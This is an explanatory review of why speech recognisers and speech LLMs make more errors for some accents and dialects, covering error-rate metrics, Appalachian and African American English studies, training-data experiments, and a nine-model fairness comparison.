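# Accent and dialect robustness of speech-based large language models: why the gap persists and how adaptation might reduce it

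## How speech language models process accents and how the gap is measured

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written words for uses such as captioning, dictation and voice assistants. Developers have recently begun to build it on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A speech LLM passes encoded audio to such a model, which then generates a transcript or a reply. Speech LLMs make fewer errors overall than most older systems, but they still get more words wrong for speakers of some accents and dialects than for others. This difference in error rate between groups of speakers is called the accent gap. The more consistent a system's accuracy is across these groups, the more robust it is to accent.

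The errors matter most where a transcript feeds into a decision. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from over 400 studies. In automatically scored job interviews, commercial recognisers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers. A test taker's first language affects automated scores on English proficiency tests. Medical dictation software makes more errors on accented speech, and dictation errors can include wrong drug names and dosages. Errors are also a nuisance in everyday use. *Speaking of accent* (Prinos, Patwari and Power, 2024) describes how Halcyon Lawrence, a speaker of Caribbean English, found that her navigation system responded correctly only when she imitated a white American accent.

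### Accent, dialect and the "standard"

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that a regional, social or first-language group shares. It includes vowels, consonants, intonation and rhythm. A dialect differs in words and grammar as well as pronunciation. In Pittsburgh, for example, "cot" and "caught" have the same vowel, according to Pittsburgh Speech, a University of Pittsburgh website. This is a difference of accent. Pittsburghers may also say "My shirt needs ironed" where other Americans would say "needs to be ironed". This is a difference of dialect, because it also appears in writing.

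Linguists use "dialect" as a neutral word. Wolfram and Schilling (2015), in *Dialects, Standards, and Vernaculars*, point out that everyone who speaks a language speaks a dialect of it, and that socially favoured varieties are dialects too. The United States has no language academy to set a standard, and American listeners tend to accept speech as standard when it lacks a few stigmatised constructions, such as the double negative. The double negative is grammatical in Spanish and Italian, though teachers often call it illogical in English. Wolfram and Schilling conclude that some dialects have low standing because of how society values the people who speak them. A "standard accent" is therefore the accent that a society treats as the norm. This matters for software because, as Lin and colleagues note, the speech collections developers use for training favour prestigious varieties.

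Speech researchers often treat one accent as the default without saying which. Prinos and colleagues analysed 22 papers from 2022 that discussed accent or dialect. Twenty treated one accent as the default, and only three of those named it. Six papers described some speakers as having no accent. In technical papers, "accented speech" usually means speech in any accent other than the default.

### One sentence through three designs

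Suppose a speaker from Pittsburgh says "he caught the last bus home after dinner". The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the average length of a word in conversation as about 250 milliseconds, so these eight words take roughly two seconds. Recognisers commonly cut a recording into overlapping frames, one every 10 milliseconds, so this 40-character sentence becomes about 200 frames. The input is much longer than the output, and nothing in the recording marks which frames belong to which letter. The three main recogniser designs differ in how they handle this mismatch and in how much knowledge of language they use to do so.

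The simplest of them maps sound straight to characters. An audio encoder, the part of a system that turns sound into a sequence of number vectors, produces about one vector for every 20 milliseconds, or 100 for this sentence. A final layer then assigns one character to each vector, and a fixed rule merges neighbouring duplicates. On its own this rule fails for a word like "dinner": the characters d-i-i-n-n-n-e-r-r shrink to "diner". The method called Connectionist Temporal Classification (CTC) adds a blank symbol to the alphabet. If a blank falls between the two n's, they survive the merging, and the system deletes the blanks afterwards. Blanks also cover silence. Many different character sequences collapse to the same text, so the probability of a text *y* given the sound *X* is a sum over all sequences *A* that collapse to it:

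$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_{A \to y} \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid X)$$

In the product, each character $a_t$ depends on the sound and on none of the other characters, so a CTC system has no language model unless engineers attach one. This is a problem for the Pittsburgh speaker, whose "caught" and "cot" sound the same. The encoder takes in the surrounding sound, but the output stage has no information that "he cot the last bus" is not English.

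An encoder-decoder system replaces the merging rule with a second network, the decoder, which writes the text piece by piece. The best-known example is OpenAI's Whisper. It works on a window of 30 seconds, or 3,000 frames, which its first layers reduce to 1,500 positions for the encoder. Before each new piece of text, the decoder computes a set of weights over all the encoder's vectors (a step called cross-attention) and combines the weighted sound with what it has already written:

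$$P(y \mid X) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, X)$$

The formula now includes the earlier words. After "he", the verb "caught" is far more likely than the noun "cot", so the decoder chooses "caught" even when the vowel could belong to either word. The decoder learns these probabilities from the transcripts in its training data (680,000 hours of speech for Whisper's second version), so researchers say it has an implicit language model. This implicit model can also cause errors. Whisper's developers, quoted by Jurafsky and Martin, report that early versions tended to write plausible but almost always incorrect names for speakers, because many of the training transcripts included the speaker's name.

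A speech LLM keeps the encoder and hands the writing to a language model that has already learned from text alone. Between the two sits a projector, a comparatively small network. *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) gives it two jobs: to shorten the audio sequence, which would otherwise be costly for the LLM to process, and to map it into the space of vectors that the LLM uses for text. *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026) writes the chain as

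$$\mathbf{H} = \text{Encoder}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{Z} = \text{Projector}(\mathbf{H})$$

where **x** is the recording, **H** the encoder's vectors and **Z** the vectors that enter the LLM. A common way to shorten the sequence is to join every *k* neighbouring vectors into one. With *k* = 5, the 100 vectors of the bus sentence become 20. These sit in the prompt next to a written instruction to transcribe, and the LLM continues from there, one piece of text at a time. One such system, Canary-Qwen, joins a speech encoder called FastConformer to the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

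Developers do not usually train all the parts at once. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) describes a recipe that trains only the projector and keeps the LLM frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) trains the projector first and adapts the LLM in a second stage. The choice of which parts to train matters for accents because, if a frozen encoder blurs two vowels together, the LLM can only infer from context which one was spoken. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) tests for losses of this kind by fitting five different encoders to the same language model.

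The LLM's knowledge of text could help or harm speakers with less favoured accents or dialects. It should easily distinguish "caught" from "cot", but it may change "My shirt needs ironed" to "My shirt needs to be ironed", the form used in most written English. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) treats the three designs as generations, with no language model, an implicit one and an explicit pretrained one, and compares nine recognisers to test whether the stronger prior widens the gaps.

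### Word error rate

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the system's output with a reference transcript, finds the smallest number of word edits that separate them, and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S* is the number of substitutions (wrong words), *D* of deletions (missing words), *I* of insertions (added words) and *N* of words in the reference. A poor transcript of the bus sentence might look like this:

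| Spoken | he | caught | the | last | bus | home | after | | dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | he | cot | the | | bus | home | after | the | dinner |
| Error | | S | | D | | | | I | |

There is one error of each type in eight words, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. Insertions can push the WER above 100%. Separating the error types helps with diagnosis. Substitutions often point to confused sounds, while a burst of insertions suggests hallucination, in which the decoder produces text with no basis in the audio.

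WER gives every word the same weight. In the example, losing "last" changes which bus the man caught, while the extra "the" does not affect the meaning, yet each counts as one error. Jurafsky and Martin report general agreement that a weighted measure would be better, but not on which one to use. Before counting errors, evaluators normally standardise the text by removing "uh" and "um", treating "I'm" and "I am" as equal, and unifying British and American spelling. The usual rules do not cover dialect grammar. If a system transcribes "My shirt needs ironed" as "My shirt needs to be ironed", the two insertions in a four-word sentence give a WER of 50%, even though the meaning is unchanged.

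The reference transcript can also be wrong, because a person typed it. Prinos and colleagues argue that transcribers make more mistakes with accents they seldom hear. These mistakes then end up in the training data and affect the test scores. Only one of the 22 papers they analysed described the accent background of anyone who labelled the speech.

### Measuring the gap between groups

Given a WER for each group of speakers, there are two common ways to express the gap. One is to subtract the lowest rate from the highest, which gives a gap in percentage points. The other is to divide the highest by the lowest. Ginjala and colleagues use this max/min ratio as their measure of fairness:

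$$\text{max/min ratio} = \frac{\max_g \text{WER}_g}{\min_g \text{WER}_g}$$

Here *g* runs over the groups, and a ratio of 1 means parity.

The gap in percentage points and the ratio between two groups' error rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new method cuts one group's word error rate from 9% to 6% and another's from 3% to 1.5%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.5, but the ratio grows from 3 to 4. The worse-served group now has 3 fewer errors per hundred words, compared with 1.5 fewer for the better-served group. The ratio still rises because the better-served group's error rate fell by half and the other's by only a third. Real systems can differ in the same way. In Ginjala and colleagues' figures for one test set, a mid-sized Whisper model has a smaller gap in points but a larger ratio than a much less accurate CTC model.

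Ginjala and colleagues prefer the ratio because it does not depend on the overall level of error, but it has its own weaknesses. A system that fails every group about equally has a ratio close to 1, which they call "low-accuracy parity". When the best-served group's WER is already low, small changes have a large effect: a fall from 1% to 0.5% doubles the ratio, though the difference is only one word in 200. The ratio also uses only two groups, and a small group can have the highest or lowest error rate by chance, so they exclude groups with fewer than 50 recordings. They recommend publishing every group's error rate alongside the relative measure. This is the sensible minimum for judging an adaptation method, because readers can calculate either gap from each group's rates before and after adaptation.

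### Ways to adapt a model without full retraining

Retraining a whole speech LLM for every accent would be expensive, and many accents have few recordings to train on, so researchers have turned to cheaper techniques.

In-context learning adapts a model by putting worked examples in its prompt. For speech, each example is a recording with its correct transcript, and the recording to transcribe comes after the examples. The model's weights do not change, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

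An embedding is a vector that represents a whole recording or sentence, computed so that similar items lie close together. Researchers can therefore search a collection for recordings that resemble a new one, or sort speakers into clusters when nobody has labelled their accents. Depending on the network that computes the vectors, similar recordings may be those that share an accent, a topic or a microphone.

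LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. It replaces a *d* × *d* weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* × *r*, *A* is *r* × *d*, and *r* is much smaller than *d*. For *d* = 2,048 and *r* = 16, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* notes that developers of speech LLMs commonly attach LoRA adapters to the language model, though the audio encoder can take them too.

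### The recordings behind the experiments

Two of the four collections of English speech that recur in this research are CMU ARCTIC and L2-ARCTIC. CMU ARCTIC, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a set of read sentences recorded mainly by North American speakers. L2-ARCTIC extends it to people who learned English as a second language. The documentation of the *L2-ARCTIC corpus* lists 24 speakers and 26,867 recordings, 27.1 hours in all. The first release covered speakers of Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Arabic. Most of the speakers read the full CMU ARCTIC set, so when error rates differ between two people reading the same sentence, vocabulary cannot be the reason. The shared sentences are a problem for in-context learning, though, because if an example in the prompt contains the test sentence read by somebody else, the model can copy the transcript.

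Common Voice is far larger and less controlled. Volunteers record themselves reading short texts, often from Wikipedia, and other contributors check the recordings. Jurafsky and Martin give its size as 33,150 hours in 133 languages. Speakers may describe their own accent, so the labels are only as precise as those descriptions. Different people also read different sentences. Ginjala and colleagues caution that a speech LLM may have been trained on the text of the exact test sentences, because LLM training data commonly includes Wikipedia.

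Meta's Fair-Speech dataset, described in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024), contains about 26,500 voice commands recorded by 593 paid speakers in the United States, who were asked for their age, gender, ethnicity and language background. Later researchers disagree about whether the speakers read the commands. Ginjala and colleagues write that all of them read the same prompted sentences, and infer that vocabulary cannot explain differences in WER. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) says they spoke without reading. If they did, groups may have chosen different words, and some of the gap between them could come from wording as well as pronunciation. Most of the speakers are native English speakers, with few for any other first language, so Fair-Speech is better suited to comparing ethnic groups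 within the United States than to comparing foreign accents.

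## Appalachian vowels and the effect of training data

Eastern Tennessee and Central Pennsylvania are both in Appalachia, a mountain region of the eastern United States, but their speakers pronounce several vowels differently. *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Lai, van Hell and Lipski, 2025) used this contrast to trace recognition errors to particular sounds. Participants read aloud a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and the Rainbow Passage, a standard text for speech research. The recogniser got more vowels wrong for the Tennessee speakers. Lai and her colleagues attributed 50.2% of the errors in the Southern recordings to a group of pronunciations called the Southern Vowel Shift.

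### How the Southern Vowel Shift causes errors

The best-known part of the shift turns "pie" into "pah", as Science News' *The southern drawl gets deconstructed* (2017) spells it. In most American accents the vowel of "pie" is a diphthong, which glides from one sound to another, but many Southerners drop the glide. *I would like a diet Sprite* (Hampton, 2025) examines this change in Southwest Virginia. Both "diet" and "Sprite" contain the vowel. In "Sprite" it comes before "t", a voiceless consonant (one made without vibrating the vocal cords), and dropping the glide before voiceless consonants is distinctly Appalachian.

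Other vowels change position. *Toward completely automated vowel extraction* (Reddy and Stanford, 2015) describes the vowels of "bait" and "bet" as moving towards each other. Those of "beat" and "bit" do the same, usually to a lesser degree, and the vowels of "boot" and "boat" move forward in the mouth.

Unlike Pittsburghers, who pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, speakers with the Southern shift can still pronounce "bait" and "bet" differently, but their "bet" may sound close to another American's "bait". The recording therefore often contains the information needed to tell the words apart, but a recogniser can use that information only if it has learned how these speakers pronounce each vowel.

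Lai and colleagues used DARLA (Dartmouth Linguistic Automation), an online tool that linguists use to transcribe recordings and measure vowels. Its recogniser has an older design with separate parts for sound and language. Given a recording *o*, it looks for the word sequence *w* that maximises the product of two probabilities:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} P(w)\,P(o \mid w)$$

The language model supplies *P(w)*, the probability of the words. The acoustic model supplies *P(o | w)*, the probability of the sound given those words, and a dictionary links each word to its pronunciation. In the version Reddy and Stanford describe, the dictionary lists Standard American pronunciations, and one of the standard acoustic models was trained on about 360 hours of audiobooks. They note that accuracy is best when the training speech comes from a dialect similar to the speaker's.

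An earlier paper on the same region and tool, *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022), reports word error rates of 59.5% for Southern speakers and 47.2% for Midland speakers. Two measures of speech rhythm did not predict the errors. Speakers whose vowels were more spread out tended to have lower error rates, especially in the Midland group, which also suggests that vowels may help explain the errors.

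The 50.2% is a share of the Southern speakers' errors, not of the gap. In the 2022 figures, the gap is only about a fifth of the Southern error rate. Word errors and vowel errors are not directly comparable, but if the proportions are at all similar, DARLA probably makes some of the same confusions for Pennsylvanians.

DARLA's recogniser is also old. *Advances in Completely Automated Vowel Analysis for Sociophonetics* (Coto-Solano, Stanford and Reddy, 2021) compared it with DeepSpeech, an end-to-end system, which learns sounds and word order together. Across 352 North American speakers, DARLA's recogniser got 46% of characters wrong and DeepSpeech got 35% wrong. According to a notice for the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* webinar of December 2026, Lai has since tried a newer end-to-end system on the Appalachian speech, and the errors seem to persist. This was a "spot-check"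 and the notice gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about current models.

Lai also went back to interviews with the speakers and found that those who described adjusting or suppressing their accent still triggered errors that mostly involved the shifted vowels. She tentatively suggests that people can consciously change the words and features they notice, but have little control over vowel shifts. If so, asking users to speak more "clearly" would not help much.

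### Identical phrases, different error rates

In the best-known earlier measurement of this kind of gap, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They matched the 19.8 hours of audio for age, gender and clip length. Across the five systems, the word error rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest rates (27% and 15%) and Apple's the highest (45% and 23%). At least half the words were wrong in 23% of the clips from Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

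The researchers then asked whether the language models or the acoustic models were responsible. Vocabulary could not explain the gap, because each system's vocabulary included 98 to 99% of the words that either group used. They could not inspect the commercial language models, so they measured the perplexity of three public ones on the transcripts. Perplexity is roughly the number of reasonable ways to continue a phrase, and a lower score means better prediction. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers'. The Black speakers used fewer different words, which probably made their speech easier to predict overall.

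The language models did have a bias against African American grammar. "He a pastor", which is grammatical in African American English, had a perplexity of 305, while "he's a pastor" had 67. But such constructions were rare. In a sample of 150 clips averaging 47 words, a linguist counted 3.5 features of African American pronunciation per clip and only 0.5 features of African American grammar.

For the most direct test, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 pairs of short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", in which a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said exactly the same words:

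| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 2.3 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 2.3 |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 1.9 |

A language model assigns the same probability to the same words no matter who says them, so it could not have caused these differences by itself. The researchers concluded that the problem lay mainly in the acoustic models. This finding applies to systems with separate components and the language models of 2020. It may not hold when a much stronger language model writes the transcript, so Ginjala and colleagues' comparison of decoders is needed.

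### Speech, recordings or training data?

A gap that remains when the words are identical has at least three possible causes. The training data may include too few speakers with the accent. The accent's sounds may overlap with those of other words in the standard accent, which makes it harder to identify the right word. Or the recordings and transcripts may differ in ways unrelated to how people speak.

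Koenecke and colleagues thought a shortage of audio from Black speakers was the likely cause, but they did not vary the training data, so they could not test this.

Lai and colleagues' work bears most directly on overlapping sounds because they compared each wrong vowel with the changes that the Southern shift predicts. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2025) examines overlap among consonants. Speakers of African American English often shorten a group of consonants at the end of a word, so "cold" can sound like "coal". Mojarad and Tang found that similar-sounding words had a stronger effect on recognisers without a separate language model, which fits the idea that context can resolve some of the overlap.

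Recording conditions are harder to rule out. In Koenecke and colleagues' study, all the white speakers were from California and all the Black speakers were from the East. Princeville, North Carolina, one of the three Black communities, had the highest median error rate (38%) and the most dialect features per word, but its interviews were also the only ones on cassette tape. In Rochester, New York, where speakers used the fewest dialect features, the median was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. This pattern suggests that dialect matters, but the tape could account for some of Princeville's error rate. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) tested Whisper on the same collection of African American speech and identified the origin of the recordings as a confounding factor.

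*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) avoids the regional mismatch by comparing four ethnic groups within the Pacific Northwest. It links errors in four commercial systems to differences in vowel quality, though audio quality could be a confounder here too. In Lai and colleagues' study, everyone read the same texts, which leaves little room for disputes over the correct transcript. Prinos and colleagues suspect that transcribers' mistakes in the training data contribute to the gap, but none of these studies tests this.

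### More speakers, more hours or more accents

In June 2025, Yong, Pratap and colleagues did vary the training data in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025). They trained many versions of a multilingual speech model with 300 million parameters on small sets of transcribed speech, separately varying the number of speakers, the minutes per speaker and the number of accents. Then they tested each version on accents missing from that training set. For example, they trained the English versions on American speakers and tested them on second-language speakers from L2-ARCTIC. They measured the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words.

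With the total amount of audio fixed, spreading it over more people lowered the error rate in all three languages:

| Language and total audio | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish, 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin, 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

Most of the English improvement came from the first few additional speakers. The Mandarin improvement was much larger, but the repeated runs with five speakers varied by several points. Using more minutes per speaker also helped, though sometimes less than adding speakers did. In Mandarin, ten speakers with 10 minutes each gave better results than five with 30 minutes each, despite providing less audio in total.

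The researchers also trained English versions on up to 40 hours of audio from a single American speaker. As the hours increased, error rates kept falling for other American speakers but stayed at around 20% for second-language speakers, so adding more of this speaker's audio widened the accent gap. A developer who tested only on American speakers would have missed this.

Adding accents to the training data did little to reduce errors. Yong and colleagues kept the number of English speakers at 20, with an hour of speech each, and replaced up to four of the Americans with speakers of other accents (one Irish, one British, one Canadian and one New Zealand). Errors on second-language speech fell slightly at first and then rose again. The Spanish results followed the same pattern, and there was no benefit in Mandarin.

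Accent coverage may still matter. The added English accents were all native ones, with one speaker each, while the test speakers' first languages included Hindi, Korean and Arabic. The experiment shows that training on a few other accents does not prepare a model for an unfamiliar one, but a recogniser for Tennessee might still benefit from recordings of Tennesseans. The training sets were also tiny compared with those used for commercial systems. Within these limits, the experiment is the best evidence that having too few speakers in the training data is one cause of errors on unfamiliar accents, and it supports recruiting many people for short recordings.

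### Where in the encoder the gap begins

The base model in that experiment had already learned from untranscribed audio in many languages. Such self-supervised models learn general patterns of speech, for example by predicting hidden stretches of a recording, before anyone trains them to transcribe. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues asked whether the gap is already present at this stage in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (April 2026).

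An encoder consists of a stack of layers, each of which transforms the vectors from the one below. Herron and colleagues froze the encoders and trained a very simple recogniser, a single linear layer, on the output of each layer in turn. They measured bias as the average distance between a group's error rate and the overall rate:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \left| \text{WER}_g - \text{WER}_{\text{all}} \right|$$

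Here *G* is a set of groups, such as native and non-native speakers. The main test data were recordings of 1,038 speakers from a collection by the audio company Sonos.

Non-native speakers and children had higher error rates from the first layer onwards. The gap started small and generally grew in later layers as overall accuracy improved, so the best layers for transcription were also nearly the most biased. The encoder of a medium-sized Whisper model, which was trained on transcribed speech, followed the same pattern. The small gap in the early layers matters less than the unequal improvement in later ones, because the early layers transcribe every group too poorly to be useful.

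Comparisons between whole models give different results, partly because of how the gap is measured. Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten models and report that the relative gap between native and non-native speakers widens as models get better at native speech. Their figures for the Speech Accent Archive are easy to compare because everyone reads the same paragraph. The smallest Whisper model has error rates of 3.6% for native and 11.9% for non-native speakers, and the medium model has 1.0% and 4.6%. The ratio rises from 3.3 to 4.6, but the absolute gap falls from 8.3 percentage points to 3.6.

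Herron and colleagues found the same bias against non-native English speakers in an encoder that had learned only from French. A shortage of accented English in pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because the encoder was given no English. The researchers suspect that some groups' speech is inherently harder to model with these methods, which would be compatible with overlapping sounds but does not prove it. Alternatively, the simple recogniser, which did learn from English, may have fitted the more common pronunciations better, though the researchers consider it too simple for this to matter much.

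They also fine-tuned the encoders on English from Common Voice. Overall accuracy improved, but the bias hardly changed, even when they added a method that trains middle layers to identify the speaker and later layers to ignore that information. However, the fine-tuning data was general English and was not chosen to help the worse-served groups.

In *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings* (2026), Coats fine-tuned six Whisper models on a 344-hour collection of Southern conversation. The word error rate on held-out recordings from the same collection fell by 37% on average. Fieldworkers made all the recordings between 1969 and 1983, so the models could have adapted to the old equipment and interview style as well as to Southern vowels. Gains were smaller on the collection of African American speech that Koenecke and colleagues used, even though, as Coats points out,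 the two varieties share features such as the missing glide in "pie".

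## Nine speech recognisers compared: where accent errors arise

Speech LLMs could add errors on top of acoustic ones, because a language model trained mostly on standard written English may "correct" non-standard speech towards the standard. In April 2026 Ginjala and colleagues compared nine recognisers to test whether this happens.

### Models and test recordings

The nine models cover all three recogniser designs. Wav2vec2-large is a CTC system with no language model, and three versions of Whisper have an implicit one. The other five are speech LLMs: Canary-Qwen, two sizes of Qwen3-ASR and two sizes of IBM's Granite-Speech. The researchers ran them on about 43,000 recordings, 16,400 from Common Voice and the rest from Fair-Speech. They then repeated the test on audio damaged by background noise, echo, inserted silence or masking, which blanks out short stretches of a recording. Each type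 of damage had three levels of severity, making twelve conditions.

Neither collection is ideal for detecting "corrected" grammar. Common Voice's prepared sentences contain little dialect grammar. Fair-Speech may contain more, because its speakers chose their own words. Veliche and colleagues created it by asking people, for example, how they would search for a song, and recording the commands they gave. The commands therefore differ in wording as well as grammar. The comparison is a better test of how models handle pronunciation than of how they treat dialect grammar.

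### Error rates by ethnic group

Black speakers had the highest word error rate in all nine models. The table gives the Fair-Speech results for three of the seven ethnic groups. The last two columns compare the groups with the highest and lowest error rates among all seven.

| Model | Language model | Black | White | Asian | Gap in points | Max/min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec2-large | None | 41.6% | 26.3% | 28.7% | 15.3 | 1.58 |
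| Whisper small | Implicit | 18.6% | 10.5% | 4.6% | 14.0 | 4.04 |
| Whisper medium | Implicit | 12.4% | 9.8% | 3.8% | 8.6 | 3.28 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Implicit | 10.2% | 9.4% | 3.3% | 7.0 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | LLM | 11.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 8.0 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | LLM | 8.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | LLM | 11.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 8.3 | 3.47 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | LLM | 13.4% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 8.1 | 2.53 |
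| Granite-Speech-8B | LLM | 12.1% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 6.8 | 2.28 |

The speech LLMs did not have wider gaps than Whisper. Their max/min ratios run from 2.28 to 3.68, and Whisper's from 3.13 to 4.04. This counts against the worry that language models widen the gap, although the systems also differ in their encoders and training data. A cleaner test would measure the gap for one encoder with and without an LLM. *Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. When an IBM encoder was joined to an LLM, the word error rate on Common Voice fell from 14.5% to 9.5%. But the paper gives only one figure for the whole test set, so it is unclear whether every accent group benefited equally.

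Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate model on Fair-Speech, with an overall word error rate of 4.73%. Its error rate was 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers, a ratio of 3.03. The ratio is large because the model makes so few errors for white speakers. No other model had a lower error rate for Black speakers or a smaller gap in percentage points. Granite-Speech-8B had the lowest ratio of the speech LLMs, and Ginjala and colleagues recommend it where fairness between ethnic groups matters most. But its error rate for Black speakers was about 12%, so Qwen3-ASR-1.7B would serve them better.

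Whisper's figures for white speakers look doubtful. Veliche and colleagues tested the same small Whisper model on the same dataset, Fair-Speech. Their error rates were close to the table's for Black speakers (17.0%) and Asian speakers (4.9%), but they found 4.5% for white speakers, compared with 10.5% in the table. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time and some Fair-Speech recordings last up to a minute, so transcripts that miss the end of a recording may partly explain the difference. The discrepancy matters because Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the largest Whisper model nearly closes the gap between Black and white speakers. When Veliche and colleagues tested the previous large version, the error rate was 9.5% for Black speakers and 4.0% for white speakers.

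The higher error rates for Black speakers do not seem to come from differences in age, gender, income or first language. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* describes a comparison of Fair-Speech participants matched on these traits, in which Black speakers still had higher error rates in all three models tested. The matching mostly removed the dataset's large gap between men and women, probably because a disproportionate share of the recordings by Black speakers came from men.

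### Invented words on Indian-accented speech

On the 511 Common Voice recordings by speakers with Indian accents, the largest Whisper model had a higher error rate than the smallest:

| Whisper version | Word error rate | Inserted words | Substituted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6% | 3.22% | 12.92% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 1.53% | 9.99% |
| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 9.62% | 8.32% |

The increase came entirely from inserted words. Without them, the error rate would have fallen from 14.4% to 11.7% and then to 9.4%, so the largest model recognised more of what people said. None of the five speech LLMs had an insertion rate above 3.1% on these recordings, and large-v3's rate for American accents was about 1%.

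Some of the invented text was fluent. One speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and large-v3 wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Critics of language models fear this kind of error because the transcript is a more ordinary sentence than the original, and a reader would have no reason to suspect it. In another case, the speaker read a sentence about an unpopular officer named Boyd, and the model wrote "the 1st day of" over and over.

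Ginjala and colleagues see this as a fault specific to Indian accents, but very few recordings may be responsible. Their 95% confidence interval for large-v3's error rate on Indian accents runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, while the medium model's runs from 11.8% to 14.6%. The width of the large-v3 interval suggests that a handful of transcripts contain most of the extra words. The researchers allowed Whisper to write up to 440 tokens (words or pieces of words) per recording, and the Indian-accented speakers said only 5,154 words in total, so one transcript stuck in a loop could add about eight percentage points, which would be much of the increase. The experiment shows that large-v3 can fail badly on Indian-accented speech, but not how often it does or whether the accent is the cause.

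The experiment also does not isolate the effect of model size, because the Whisper models differ in training data. According to the *Whisper* model card, OpenAI trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of loosely labelled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by an earlier Whisper model, but trained the smaller versions on 680,000 hours. If the earlier model invented words, large-v3 could have learned to do the same, though the experiment did not test this.

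Decoding settings also affect repetition. Ginjala and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and never revises earlier ones. OpenAI recommends two partial remedies for repetition: beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts, and temperature scheduling, which decodes again with more randomness when a transcript looks faulty. A product that uses these methods might produce fewer loops than the experiment did.

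### Does audio compression explain the accent gap?

Ginjala and colleagues argue that audio compression, which shortens the encoder's output for the LLM, can remove the fine phonetic detail needed to understand unfamiliar accents. They found that the accent ratio rose with the degree of compression across three models of roughly similar size, from 1.82 to 2.00 to 3.30. They conclude that the design of the audio encoder matters more for fairness than the size of the LLM.

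The labels "low", "medium" and "high" suggest larger differences than the models have. Qwen3-ASR passes 12.5 vectors per second to its language model, according to Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report*. Canary-Qwen, in the middle category, has the same rate, and Granite-Speech is only slightly lower at 10. The three models also learned from very different amounts of audio:

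| Model | Compression label | Vectors per second | Training audio | Accent ratio, all groups | Ratio of Indian to US accents | Ethnicity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Low | 12.5 | About 40 million hours | 1.82 | 1.35 | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Medium | 12.5 | About 235,000 hours | 2.00 | 1.23 | 3.47 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | High | 10 | About 60,000 hours | 3.30 | 1.24 | 2.53 |

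Granite-Speech compresses audio differently, using a projector called a Q-former. It takes 15 encoder vectors at a time, which cover 0.3 seconds of speech. Three trained "queries" each draw a weighted mixture from those vectors, and only the three mixtures go on to the language model. When Saon and colleagues compared the Q-former with a simpler projector that shortened the audio by the same amount, the Q-former had the lower error rate on Common Voice (9.6% compared with 10.4%). Mixing the vectors could blur small differences between sounds, but this result gives no sign that the Q-former loses more useful information than the simpler projector. Saon and colleagues did not test accents separately.

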